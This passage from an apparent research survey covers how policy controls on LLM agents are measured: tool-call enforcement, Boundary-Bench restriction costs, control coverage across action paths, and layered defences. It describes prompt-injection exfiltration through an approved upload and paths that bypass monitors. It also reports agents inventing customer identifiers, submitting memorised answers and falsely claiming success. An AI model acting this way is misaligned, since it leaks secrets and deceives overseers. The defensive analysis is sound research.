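Here $T$ is the number of tasks, $C_t$ is 1 if the agent completes task $t$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $V_t$ is the number of violations. Three agents built on GPT-4o completed 24.3% of the tasks on average, but only 15.0% without a violation, so they broke at least one rule in about 38% of the tasks they completed. These figures use each agent's best of three attempts. For 2% to 5% of the tasks, depending on the agent, all three attempts succeeded without a violation.

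CuP also fell as the number of rules per task rose, from 18.2% with one rule to 7.1% with five or more. The completion rate ignoring the rules hardly varied, so task difficulty does not explain the fall.

The gap between completion and CuP is a poor measure of how well an agent follows policies. The weakest agent, WebVoyager, had a gap of only 2.5 points (12.8% completion and 10.3% CuP) because it seldom got far enough into a task for a rule to apply. Weak models look resistant to prompt injection for much the same reason.

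### Enforcement at the tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents software of the same name that enforces rules from outside the agent's model. The software checks every tool call against a list of permitted tools and arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. A rule might permit Slack messages to Alice and nobody else. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more about the task.

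Progent uses a solver (a program that settles logical questions exactly) to check whether a proposed policy allows only calls that the current policy already allows. If so, Progent adopts the change automatically. Otherwise the change needs approval, so an attacker who fools the model that writes the rules still can't widen the agent's permissions unnoticed.

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with little change in utility. Shi and colleagues set the approval step to accept every expansion, as a careless user might, so the protection must have come from the rules, which seldom allowed the call an attacker needed. When a person reviewed the rules, the rate fell to zero.

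Progent can also apply a company's fixed rules on top of the rules written for the task. In the AgentDojo experiment, though, the fixed rules only allowed harmless read-only tools. The result is good evidence for fitting an agent's permissions to each request, but it doesn't show how well a company's written policy would work.

CaMeL, the redesigned agent that stopped every attack in the MetaPI experiments, enforces a fixed policy. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) cites its developers as reporting that CaMeL lowered task success by several points and used 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for). Task success fell much more in MetaPI's tests on AppWorld.

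*AgentDyn* (2026) also found that results depended on the environment when it compared five defences on AgentDojo and on its own, more changeable tasks. An undefended GPT-4o agent completed about half the tasks under attack on both benchmarks. Most of the defended agents stayed above 50% on AgentDojo, but on the new tasks every defended GPT-4o agent completed far fewer tasks than the undefended one. Attacks on the defended agents rarely succeeded there, mainly because the defences also blocked so much legitimate work. The loss of utility measured on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of the loss in another environment.

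Counting blocked actions can also give a false impression of safety. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) added enforcement to τ-bench and blocked up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules. Yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a violation. They often got past the mandatory identity check by inventing a customer's identifier. Both models were small (GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B), and stronger ones might recover better after a refusal. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) rates the certainty of the finding as very low because nobody has independently replicated it.

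### Boundary-Bench: three levels of restriction

Each of these experiments compares an unrestricted agent with the same agent under one kind of restriction. Davidovich and three colleagues built Boundary-Bench to measure what happens as the restrictions tighten. All four work at Accomplish AI, a company in this field, which also paid for the experiment. They released the software so others can check the results.

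Davidovich and colleagues used the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, such as compiling a program or setting up a web server from the command line. They tested 12 bundles, each a fixed pairing of a model with a harness. Anthropic's models ran in Claude Code, OpenAI's in Codex, Grok 4.5 in Grok Build and the other four models in Terminus-2. Every bundle attempted every task three times at each of three levels, for a total of 9,612 trials.

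| Level | Network | Filesystem | Privilege |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (open) | Unrestricted | Writable | Administrator ("root") |
| Non-root | Unrestricted | No added restrictions | Ordinary user |
| NIST-derived high (strict) | 205 approved domains, through a proxy | Read-only outside the workspace and a few temporary folders | Ordinary user with no way to regain privileges |

Each level keeps the restrictions of the one before. The strict level is named after SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Davidovich and colleagues map the network limits to the catalogue's controls on boundary protection, the filesystem limits mainly to access and information flow, and the privilege limits to least privilege. They do not claim that the setup complies with the standard.

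The operating system applies the restrictions to every program the agent starts. The agent's instructions don't mention them, so it encounters a limit only when a web request or a file operation fails. A company could list its restrictions in the instructions, which might prevent some wasted effort, so the experiment may overstate how much a policy hinders an agent whose instructions describe it.

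Boundary-Bench covers the network and endpoint control planes. It lets the agent read any file that its user account has permission to read. The approved domains include GitHub and every address under amazonaws.com, where an attacker could rent storage and have the agent send files to it. The experiment has no attacker, and Davidovich and colleagues state that they measure how much the restrictions reduce performance, not how much security the restrictions provide.

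### Changes in success and cost

For bundle $m$ at level $\ell$, let $SR_m(\ell)$ be the percentage of trials that pass and $C_m(\ell)$ the mean cost per task. The two measures of change are:

$$\Delta SR_m(\ell) = SR_m(\ell) - SR_m(\text{control})$$

$$\Delta C_m(\ell) = 100 \times \frac{C_m(\ell) - C_m(\text{control})}{C_m(\text{control})}$$

Changes in success are in percentage points, and changes in cost are percentages of the bundle's cost at the open level. Claude Sonnet 5 passed 73.4% of trials at the open level and 55.1% at the strict level, a drop of 18.3 points. Its cost for one pass through all 89 tasks rose from $113.89 to $138.21, an increase of 21.4%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell less, from 82.0% to 74.9% (7.1 points), but its cost rose more, from $46.20 to $123.49 (167.3%).

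| Model | Success, open (%) | Success, strict (%) | Change (points) | Cost, open ($) | Cost, strict ($) | Change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9 | 74.2 | −9.7 | 45.59 | 58.88 | +29.2 |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0 | 74.9 | −7.1 | 46.20 | 123.49 | +167.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.0 | 63.3 | −15.7 | 24.60 | 30.27 | +23.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0 | 67.8 | −11.2 | 316.44 | 375.30 | +18.6 |
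| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5 | 65.2 | −12.3 | 215.26 | 290.11 | +34.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.9 | 63.3 | −11.6 | 123.44 | 164.23 | +33.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4 | 55.1 | −18.3 | 113.89 | 138.21 | +21.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.4 | 55.8 | −17.6 | 30.12 | 39.40 | +30.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3 | 54.7 | −17.6 | 24.93 | 36.62 | +46.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9 | 53.9 | −18.0 | 13.28 | 15.41 | +16.0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 59.6 | 44.2 | −15.4 | 19.34 | 26.26 | +35.8 |
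| Qwen3.7 Max | 56.9 | 40.4 | −16.5 | 19.82 | 26.63 | +34.4 |

Every bundle did worse on both success and cost at the strict level than at the open level. The order by success was nearly the same at both levels (a rank correlation of about 0.97), and the order by cost was identical. Davidovich and colleagues' conclusion that nobody can predict performance under a policy from unrestricted scores is therefore too strong for rankings, but it holds better for choices between bundles that are close at the open level. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 cost almost the same at the open level, but at the strict level Grok cost twice as much as Sol for practically the same success.

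The changes alone also don't show how the models' results compare. Grok's cost increased by far the most, but at the strict level it was still cheaper than Claude Sonnet 5, and its pass rate was almost 20 percentage points higher.

With three trials per task, small differences mean little. Davidovich and colleagues give standard deviations across the three repetitions, mostly between one and four points, but no confidence intervals for comparisons between bundles. Sonnet's loss of 18.3 points is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference between that and Luna's loss of 18.0 points could easily be.

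### Tasks that the policy rules out

Some of the drop in success at the strict level was unavoidable. To find out how much, Davidovich and colleagues replayed Terminal-Bench's own reference solution to each task at that level. Fifty still worked. For another 32 tasks, they wrote a new solution that stayed within the policy, for example by installing software in the workspace instead of system-wide. The remaining seven tasks had no permitted solution. Six require files in places that the policy makes read-only, and the seventh needs a file from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets that is not among the approved domains.

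On the 82 tasks that remain possible at the strict level, Sonnet's loss is 13.5 points, compared with 18.3 across all tasks, and Grok's is 2.4, compared with 7.1. Grok's cost rose by 68% on those 82 tasks and by 167% overall. Most of the overall increase came from Grok's long attempts at the other seven tasks, which had no permitted solution at the strict level. Grok spent $1.28 on those seven at the open level and $47.85 at the strict level. A company should care about that expense, but it could address it with a spending limit or an instruction to stop and ask, without necessarily loosening the policy.

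Some graders were also at fault. One task asks the agent to build SQLite, a database program, and make it available to run by name. At the strict level agents built it correctly in their workspace, but the grader looked only where the administrator's account would find it, so all 36 trials failed. Davidovich and colleagues changed the grader to look in the workspace as well, and success rose from 0% to 80.6%, compared with 97.2% at the open level. They repaired five graders this way and applied the same repairs at every level. A second task rose from 0% to 19.4%, and the other three did not change. (The success rates in the table above come from the original graders.)

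Together these corrections remove about half of the apparent loss. The average loss across the 12 bundles falls from 14.3 points on all 89 tasks to 8.6 on the 82 possible tasks, and to 7.4 when those 82 are scored with the repaired graders.

A grader can also pass trials that should fail. In the Hugging Face task, agents must report the number of tokens in a dataset, and 13 trials at the strict level passed even though the agents couldn't download the data. They submitted the exact expected number, and the grader only checked that it appeared in the answer file. The models had probably seen the answer in training, although this can't be proved from the logs. Without the audit, these trials would have looked like evidence that the task was still possible.

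### What agents do when a control stops them

Most of the drop in task success came from removing the agent's administrator rights. On the 82 possible tasks, with the repaired graders, average success fell from 72.5% to 66.9% when the agent became an ordinary user. Adding the network, filesystem and remaining privilege limits lowered it to 65.1%.

The agents rarely gave up. Only 2.4% of runs at the open level and 2.7% at the strict level failed after an unusually short time. Between those levels, the share of runs that used up their time limit rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and the share that finished with a wrong solution rose from 12.8% to 15.5%.

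To find the source of the extra cost, Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times at each policy level on each of two tasks. On a compilation task, its success rate stayed at 84% under the strict policy, but the median cost was 2.9 times as high. On a task that involved training an image classifier, the success rate fell from 90% to 29% and the median cost tripled. Almost all of the cost increase came from workarounds, such as rebuilding blocked tools from source code or looking for substitute data. If only success rates had been reported, the policy would have appeared to have no effect on the compilation task.

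Whether a workaround is acceptable depends on why the rule exists. When the proxy blocked the main archive of packages for the statistical language R, agents tried other sources until they found the package they needed in an approved one. If the company only wanted to limit traffic to known sites, this was good work. If it had blocked the archive because nobody had vetted the package, the agents followed the rule but defeated its purpose. Boundary-Bench scores the finished task, so both cases count as successes.

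Counts of blocked actions are also hard to interpret because package installers often retry by themselves, so ten refusals in a firewall's log may come from a single decision by the agent. At the strict level, 675 of the 2,051 trials with complete records had at least one blocked action. Network refusals made up 90.5% of all blocked actions, largely because a trial that had any usually had about ten.

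The audit predicted much of the trouble the strict policy would cause before any agent ran. On the 50 tasks whose reference solution still worked under the policy, success fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%, and costs were on average 1.14 times as high. On the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and costs were 2.59 times as high. A company with scripts for its routine jobs could replay them under a proposed policy to find the likely problems without paying to run a model.

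### The same model in another harness

Davidovich and colleagues also swapped the harnesses of GPT-5.6 Luna (the cheapest model) and Grok 4.5. They chose Grok 4.5 as the most expensive option among those with the best trade-offs between success and cost.

| Model | Harness | Success, open (%) | Success, strict (%) | Cost, open ($) | Cost, strict ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Codex | 71.9 | 53.9 | 13.28 | 15.41 |
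| GPT-5.6 Luna | Grok Build | 34.5 | 25.5 | 12.85 | 10.26 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok Build | 82.0 | 74.9 | 46.20 | 123.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | Codex | 76.8 | 62.9 | 61.69 | 122.32 |

At the open level, Luna scored 37.4 points lower in Grok Build than in Codex, its own harness, on the same tasks and under the same policy. That drop was about twice the one caused by the strict policy in Codex. Anyone who had tested Luna only in Grok Build would have badly underestimated the model.

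The effect of the policy also depends on the pairing of model and harness. Grok lost 7.1 points in its own harness, Grok Build, but 13.9 in Codex. Luna lost 18.0 points in Codex and 9.0 in Grok Build. However, it had fewer successes to lose in Grok Build and kept about three-quarters of them in both harnesses, so the smaller loss doesn't show that Grok Build works better under restrictions. The swap included only two models, so it is hard to say how common such large effects are.

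The results for Claude Fable 5 come from a mixture of two models. Its safety classifiers pass flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, which answered 29.9% of the requests in Fable's trials. Davidovich and colleagues kept this arrangement because customers get the same one, so the results are realistic for a buyer.

### What to record in a test under a policy

A tester needs to publish the policy in enough detail for someone else to enforce it. Describing Boundary-Bench's policy as "restricted internet access" would not be enough, because adding Hugging Face's domains to the approved list would make one of the seven impossible tasks possible. Davidovich and colleagues print all 205 domains and the read-only folders.

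The tester also has to prove that the policy was active. Before the agent starts, Boundary-Bench checks each sandbox. It attempts forbidden operations, tries to get around the controls (for example, by connecting to a numerical address instead of a domain name), and confirms that permitted operations still work. If a required check fails, the software discards the attempt and starts again in a new sandbox. Testing the permitted operations matters because a sandbox with no working network would block every forbidden connection and look secure.

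The results should show which tasks remain possible under the policy, and ideally separate those that need a new approach from those that the old approach still solves. The impossible tasks are worth keeping because they test whether an agent recognises a conflict with the policy, stops and reports it, as most employers would want. τ²-bench gives credit for a correct refusal, while Boundary-Bench counts it as a failure, the same as repeated futile attempts.

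A comparison has to measure success and cost on the same runs. At the strict level, running Luna cost $10.26 in Grok Build and $15.41 in Codex. But Luna completed fewer than half as many tasks in Grok Build, so each completed task cost about 45 cents there and 32 cents in Codex.

Another laboratory could repeat the test from these records, but the test's policy may not suit a particular company. In *Towards Enterprise-Ready Computer Using Generalist Agent*, Marreed, Oved and colleagues (2025) argue that realistic benchmarks should mirror each organisation's own environment and policies. Several of these researchers also worked on ST-WebAgentBench. Boundary-Bench's tasks all come from one command-line benchmark, and an agent that handles invoices would face different limits, such as payment approvals and access to customer records. The method could be used for such tasks if someone supplied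 reference solutions.

To decide whether the strict policy is worth losing an average of 7.4 points of success, a company would also need the attack success rate at each level, measured on the same bundles against an attacker who knows which domains are approved.

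## Measurements of which actions each control checks

Boundary-Bench enforced its restrictions in the operating system, so they applied to every program the agent started. Many of the controls that companies buy run in the harness, or in a gateway between the harness and its tools, and can allow or refuse only the actions that reach them. A control's coverage is the share of an agent's actions that it evaluates. If coverage is poor, the control gives poor protection even when its rules are excellent.

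Ethane requires all network traffic to pass through the enforcement point. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies two earlier, more general forms of this idea to agents. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation (1975) requires a check on every access to a protected object, and Anderson's reference monitor (1972) is the component that does the checking. Whether a control meets the requirement depends on the deployment as well as the product. The same gateway can have complete coverage in a sandbox with no other exit and poor coverage on a developer's laptop.

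### What tests of tool calls leave out

Suppose a gateway is meant to refuse uploads to unapproved addresses. A tester has the agent call the upload tool with 100 forbidden addresses, and the gateway refuses every call. In the company's daily work, however, a fifth of the agent's uploads come from programs it runs in its sandbox, and those uploads bypass the gateway. The gateway checks only 80% of uploads, but it gets a perfect score because the test included none that bypass it. *Kairos* (2026) describes this as a general limit of monitors placed where the harness sends out tool calls, because they can observe only the actions an agent declares.

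Researchers have tested many defences this way. The Progent and CaMeL papers, for example, measure those defences on AgentDojo, where the agent acts only through tools. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to include the missing actions. Their software, also called ActPlane, enforces rules in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs need the kernel to open a file, start another program or use the network, so a control there can reach actions that never appear as tool calls.

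Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules from the instruction files of software projects and had an agent produce five traces (records of simulated work) for each rule, two that complied with it and three that broke it. The violations included direct tool calls and indirect ways to get the same effect. Three controls that inspect tool calls detected between 34% and 40% of the 114 violations, while ActPlane detected 77.2%. All four did about equally well on the direct calls, so a test with only direct calls would have shown no advantage to checking in the kernel.

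These results come from the developers, who also chose the mix of violations. A larger share of direct calls would have narrowed the gap. ActPlane also wrongly blocked 18 of the 76 compliant traces, compared with 24 to 28 for the other three controls.

### Fifteen paths and eight placements

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, measured the coverage of controls that other developers had built. They started with a list of action paths, the routes by which a model's decision can have an effect. The list has 15 paths in nine families:

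- tools that run inside the harness's own process
- programs that the harness starts
- direct network connections
- calls to remote tool servers
- calls to tool servers on the same machine
- tool calls nested inside other tools
- delegation to another agent
- jobs for later execution
- channels that involve no tool call

The list separates paths by what a control could observe. A tool that only calculates something in memory and a tool that writes a file both run inside the harness, but they are on different paths because only writing the file involves the kernel.

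Toyoda and colleagues drew up the list in discussion with two AI models, comparing proposals until they agreed. This doesn't guarantee the list is complete, and splitting or merging some of the paths would change the totals.

They then identified eight places where products in use put controls, and derived an outcome for each path under each placement. An action is "checked" if it passes through an enforcement point, "prevented" if something outside the policy stops it (such as a block on outgoing connections), and "bypassed" if neither happens. Some outcomes depend on how a company connects its systems. For example, a harness's permission system covers delegated work only if the second agent uses the same permissions.

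Actions that the control evaluated and allowed also count as "checked". Tallam calls checking "mediation" and uses "enforcement" only when the control blocks or changes the action.

These are the derived totals for the 15 paths:

| Placement | Checked | Prevented | Depends on setup | Bypassed | What the control can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | Nothing |
| Gateway for remote tools | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 | Content and headers of tool requests |
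| The same gateway, with direct outgoing connections blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 | As above |
| The same, with local tool servers also routed through the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 | As above |
| The harness's own permission system | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 | Tool name, arguments and session |
| Harness permissions plus a gateway for remote tools | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 | All of the above |
| Policy engine inside the harness process | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 | Argument values |
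| Operating-system kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 | File paths, network addresses and the history of processes |

The kernel could check the most paths, but its records contain the least information about what the agent is doing. When an agent uploads a report, a gateway can read the tool, file and recipient named in the request. The kernel records that some program opened a file and connected to an address, but not the file's contents, the tool's name or the session. It also records the activity of every unrelated program on the machine. These records make it hard to apply a rule against sending customer names outside the company. ActPlane recovers some of the missing information by labeling sensitive sources and passing the labels from files to programs to network connections.

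Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining controls below the kernel gives a company more detail about the actions it already checks, but no more coverage. This is correct for the number of checked paths, because the harness's permission system already checks all five paths that any placement below the kernel is sure to check. But a company also benefits from the paths it blocks. Using every placement below the kernel together would check five paths and prevent one. Five others would bypass the controls, and the remaining four would depend on the setup.

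The table also seems to understate what a gateway adds to the harness's permissions. The combined row counts two paths as bypassed, even though a gateway alone can check them under some setups.

One of the five paths that bypass every placement below the kernel is debatable too. It covers file and network operations that the harness carries out itself, and Toyoda and colleagues give Claude Code's tools for reading, writing and editing files as examples. They write that a tool call exists on this path, so a permission system that inspects tool calls could presumably check some of these operations.

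### Prediction and replay

The guardscope software has two stages. The static stage analyses a control's source code and predicts whether the control can check each path. It describes what the control would have to intercept, identifies the files containing the relevant code, and gives a verdict of checkable, not checkable, conditional or uncertain. Toyoda and colleagues also assigned several dozen systems to the eight placements, mostly from documentation. Most fell into placements with narrow coverage, and ActPlane was the only kernel-level control among them that enforces a policy.

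In the empirical stage, the software sets up one placement on a server, with a real harness and a real control, and runs a fixed workload of 15 actions. These actions are separate from the 15 paths and use only four of them. Seven of the actions are tool calls to remote and local servers. The other eight are direct network connections, program starts, file writes and uses of credentials. The software feeds prepared actions to the harness instead of using a model, because a model might choose a different tool on each run, and a tester couldn't then tell whether the control or the model had changed the result.

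Before each measurement, the software attempts an action that the policy must forbid. It continues only if the control refuses the action and records the refusal. It then opens a measurement window, runs the 15 actions, closes the window and collects the records. Throughout the run, a separate sensor called Tracee records events in the kernel, and no component under test can alter or replace it.

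The last step compares the two sets of records. Suppose one of the actions writes a file. If the kernel recorded the write and the control recorded no decision, the action bypassed the control. If the control recorded a decision to allow the write, the action counts as checked and allowed. If the control recorded a refusal, the software looks for the write in the kernel's records and reports a failed denial if it finds the write. When the evidence is insufficient, the software classes the action as indeterminate.

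### What the runs found

For the gateway placements, Toyoda and colleagues used the enforcement module of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. It checked only the remote tool calls when it ran as a simple gateway. Blocking direct outgoing connections also prevented the two direct network actions. Routing local tool servers through the gateway let it check all seven tool calls.

The harness's permission system, its policy engine, and the permission system combined with a gateway each checked the same seven tool calls. The other eight actions took effect in these runs without any control checking them.

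ActPlane also checked seven of the 15 actions. It allowed six and stopped one, an attempt to start a program. It missed all seven tool calls and one of the two direct network actions because it had no hook (a point in the kernel where its code runs) that covered them. Together, ActPlane and the harness's permission system would have checked 14 of the 15 actions if each had worked as it did alone. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining controls at different layers, but did not run these two together.

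They describe all the runs as confirming their derived outcomes. For the kernel, that is true only if the derived figure is a maximum. A control that made full use of the kernel position would have checked all four paths in the workload, and therefore all 15 actions. ActPlane checked fewer than half of those actions, so a product's placement alone is a poor predictor of its coverage.

Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, found that ActPlane did as well as other controls on direct tool calls. The results probably differ because the calls did different things. Zheng and colleagues' traces imitate coding work, in which a tool call often runs a command on the same machine, which the kernel records. The calls in guardscope's workload went to tool servers, and ActPlane's hooks did not check them. In a larger safety test by Zheng and colleagues, ActPlane stopped 78 of 106 unsafe outcomes. Some of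 the other 28 occurred inside services that its hooks did not observe.

Toyoda and colleagues repeated some of their measurements and got the same counts each time. They tested the simplest gateway placement with a second harness, and five of the eight placements on two types of processor.

The workload tests only 32 combinations of path and placement (four paths under eight placements) out of the 120 in the table of derived outcomes. Every outcome that depends on the setup is among the 88 untested combinations. A control may also check an action and wrongly allow it. ActPlane refused one action, which shows that it can stop an action but not how often it would make the right decision under attack.

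The number of checked paths also does not give the share of a particular company's actions that a control evaluates. If $w_i$ is the share of an agent's actions that take path $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the control checks that path and 0 if it doesn't, the share is

$$\text{coverage} = \sum_{i=1}^{15} w_i c_i$$

Suppose a customer-service agent performs 90% of its actions through remote tools, while a coding agent performs 5% of its actions that way. A simple gateway that checks only remote tool calls would evaluate 90% of the first agent's actions but only 5% of the second's. An attacker may steer an agent towards an unchecked path, so a company can't dismiss that path just because the agent seldom uses it in ordinary work.

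### How reliable kernel records are

Kernel records are a useful reference because the control under test doesn't write them, but a tester still has to match each kernel event to an action by the agent. *AgentSight* (2025) describes an earlier way to do this, by capturing both the traffic between agent and model and the system calls (the requests that programs make to the kernel). *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) points out that such matching requires the system to pass a stable identifier into the programs that carry out each action.

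In guardscope, each tool call carries an identifier that the control must repeat in its own record. The control can get the identifier only from the call, so guardscope can detect an invented record. An action that bypasses every control leaves no such record, so guardscope identifies it by its target, such as a file that only that test action uses. This is easy in a fixed workload but harder in a working company, where several people and programs may use the same file and the kernel record doesn't show which user's request led to a particular change.

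Sensors can also lose events. Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, examined 13 tools that record kernel activity and found that most cannot guarantee complete and unaltered records. To estimate losses, they produced a known number of events, such as 50,000 program starts, and counted how many a tool recorded:

$$\text{loss} = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{n_{\text{recorded}}}{n_{\text{expected}}}\right)$$

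Four of the systems they tested lost between 90% and 100% of the events in most workloads, while a fifth lost none. They also report considerable losses among general monitoring agents, a group that includes Tracee.

Losses this large are unlikely in guardscope's runs, because 15 actions strain a sensor far less than 50,000 events do, and guardscope requires a health report from Tracee for every run. But even one lost record could hide a serious failure, because guardscope confirms a refusal by the absence of the forbidden action from the kernel's records. If the sensor missed that action, a failed refusal would look successful. A tester could check for lost records by adding a known number of harmless events to the run and verifying that the sensor recorded them all.

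### Coverage in product documentation

Vendors and analysts usually describe coverage by type of risk or function. Microsoft's *owasp llm top10 mapping* compares the company's toolkit with a list of ten risks from OWASP, an organisation that publishes guidance on software security. It grades the toolkit's coverage of prompt injection as partial, and states that one mechanism applies only to agents connected through Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's software library for building agents. A buyer can learn from such a grade which threats the toolkit has features for, but not which of an agent's actions those features inspect.

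In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) made a wider comparison of this kind, coding 22 tools for running and monitoring agents on four layers of governance: control of a single agent, interactions between agents, human oversight, and the operation of many agents at scale. These layers are management functions and do not correspond to the control planes described earlier. The table gives the number of tools with "full" coverage of each layer.

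| Type of tool | Single agent | Interactions | Human oversight | Operation at scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails and gateways (6 tools) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitoring and evaluation (9 tools) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Orchestration and human approval (7 tools) | 6 | 0 | 7 | 1 |

Guardrails and monitoring tools each concentrate on one layer, whereas orchestration tools cover two. A company that buys a guardrail and a monitoring product will probably still need something else for human oversight. No tool fully covers interactions between agents, and only three cover them partially. Telukunta and colleagues accept that low demand may explain part of this gap, since few companies yet run large groups of agents that work together.

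A tool is rated "full" for a layer if its documentation describes even one relevant mechanism in operational detail, and "partial" if the documentation claims a mechanism but gives few details. A vendor could therefore raise its rating by improving the documentation without changing the tool. The division between types of tool also weakens when partial ratings count, because five of the six guardrails and gateways then have some coverage of oversight and of operation at scale. Telukunta and colleagues worked only from documentation. They report agreement between coders for a separate study of incidents, but not for the tool ratings.

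Both studies rate the gateway LiteLLM from documentation. Telukunta and colleagues rate it as fully covering the single-agent layer. Toyoda and colleagues assign its ordinary setup to the placement that checks one of 15 paths, or three if the gateway also handles local tool servers. Both ratings can be right, because a product can have well-documented controls that don't check most of an agent's actions.

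### Requirements for a cross-plane test

The tester should publish where each control sits and what else the deployment blocks or routes through it. Microsoft's gateway module, for example, gave a different result in each of three setups. Comparing two platforms also requires using the same list of paths for both, because a total such as "five paths checked" can refer to different paths on each.

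The test needs an observer that is independent of the controls. For actions on a company's own machines, this can be a kernel sensor. For actions that take effect in an outside service, the tester needs other evidence, such as a receipt from the service or the file that arrived there. When guardscope runs without its sensor, it labels the results "self-reported" and "unverified". A buyer could apply the same labels to any vendor's coverage figure that is based only on the product's own logs.

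As in Boundary-Bench, the tester also has to confirm that each control is active before measuring anything. ActPlane loaded on only one of the three kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues tried. If they had tested on either of the others, they would have recorded 15 bypassed actions and blamed the product's design instead of the failed installation. In a company, the same fault would leave agents running without a control that the administrator believed was active.

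With a single control, attempting one forbidden action is enough to show whether the control checks it. When several controls run in sequence, the first to refuse an action stops it from reaching the rest, so testing each control requires a forbidden action that the earlier ones allow. The tester should also try a permitted action, as Boundary-Bench does.

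## Experiments on several controls working together

Companies often run several controls at once, expecting that an attack will have to get past all of them. If a guard misses a share $m_1$ of attacks and a sandbox misses a share $m_2$, the two together miss a share $m_1 m_2$ only if every attack meets both controls and the controls miss attacks independently of each other. When each misses 10%, that combined share is 1%. The way a company connects its controls can let some attacks skip one of them, even when each control works as designed.

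### An approved upload with a secret in it

In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) give an agent small coding tasks in a project folder that contains an invented secret. Some of the tasks include uploading a status report to an approved service. The attacks are indirect prompt injections in material such as the project's documentation. The most informative attack gets the agent to send the secret to the approved service.

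A guard in the harness checks each tool call the model proposes, including the destination of any web request. A sandbox gives the agent's programs no network connection and makes protected files read-only. Because the sandbox would also block requests that the guard has approved, a mediator outside the sandbox sends them.

The agent may read the secret, since ordinary work often involves reading configuration files. The intended policy lets the agent publish the results of its task but forbids it to send the secret anywhere. The guard's rule covers only part of this policy, because it checks where a request goes but not what the request contains.

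Singh and Srinivasa ran their two main sets of tasks in November 2026. The smaller set has seven attack tasks and four legitimate ones (without an attack), and the larger has 18 and 12. They ran every task twice under each of five configurations, for $(7+4)\times 5\times 2 = 110$ runs of the smaller set and $(18+12)\times 5\times 2 = 300$ of the larger. In the table, harm is the number of attack runs with a harmful effect, and success is the number of legitimate runs that completed the task.

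| Configuration | Harm, 110-run set | Success, 110-run set | Harm, 300-run set | Success, 300-run set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, with a check on content | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

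The researchers observed no harm with the sandbox alone, but every legitimate task that needed the network failed. These failures were one upload task, run twice, in the smaller set and half of the legitimate tasks in the larger set. The share of legitimate tasks that failed therefore depends mainly on how many upload tasks the researchers included.

The mediator restored every upload but also delivered secrets. In the larger set, the guard alone allowed four disclosures and two changes to protected files. Adding the sandbox and mediator prevented the file changes, but four disclosures still occurred. The sandbox could not stop them because the mediator's requests never passed through it.

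No component malfunctioned. The guard accepted an approved destination, the sandbox blocked the network, and the mediator sent what the guard had accepted. Singh and Srinivasa call this a confused-deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The guard could have read the content of the request, so a better rule might have caught the secret.

### Rules about content

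The fifth configuration adds a rule that checks requests for text from sensitive files. At the start of a run, the software records the lines in those files, except comments and very short lines. The mediator then refuses any request that contains one of the recorded lines in full. This stopped both disclosures in the smaller set without blocking any legitimate uploads. In the larger set, the agent twice sent the secret's value without the rest of its line, so the check found no match. Both cases came from the same task, so they count as one weakness.

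In a separate study of 72 runs, Singh and Srinivasa tried a rule based on the session's history. Once the agent had opened a sensitive file, the rule blocked all further web requests and commands, much as Tallam's reasoning plane blocks an upload after the agent has opened payroll data. The rule prevented the disclosures, but it also blocked every legitimate upload that came after such a read, as well as several commands that only processed a public file.

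Another control listed exactly what the agent could publish. In a 12-run experiment, the list stopped both attacks, but it also stopped both legitimate uploads because the agent had written a line break as two visible characters and the list required an actual line break. In four further runs, a revised rule that accepted equivalent formats let both legitimate uploads through and still stopped both attacks. This approach suits a fixed status message but would not work for a weekly report whose text nobody knows in advance.

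### Delivered data and changed files

In this experiment, the controls' logs could not show whether the secret had leaked. The guard's decision is "allowed" whether or not the report contains the secret, and the sandbox has nothing to record about a request that the mediator sends.

Singh and Srinivasa therefore set up two receiving servers, one approved and one unapproved, and put a new random token in the secret for each run. After each run, their software searched the received requests for the token and compared the project's files with their earlier state. They counted a run as harmful if the token reached either server, if any request reached the unapproved server, or if the agent added or changed a protected file.

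The agent's account was also unreliable. After each of the four refusals under the exact list, the agent claimed to have published the report, although the servers had received nothing.

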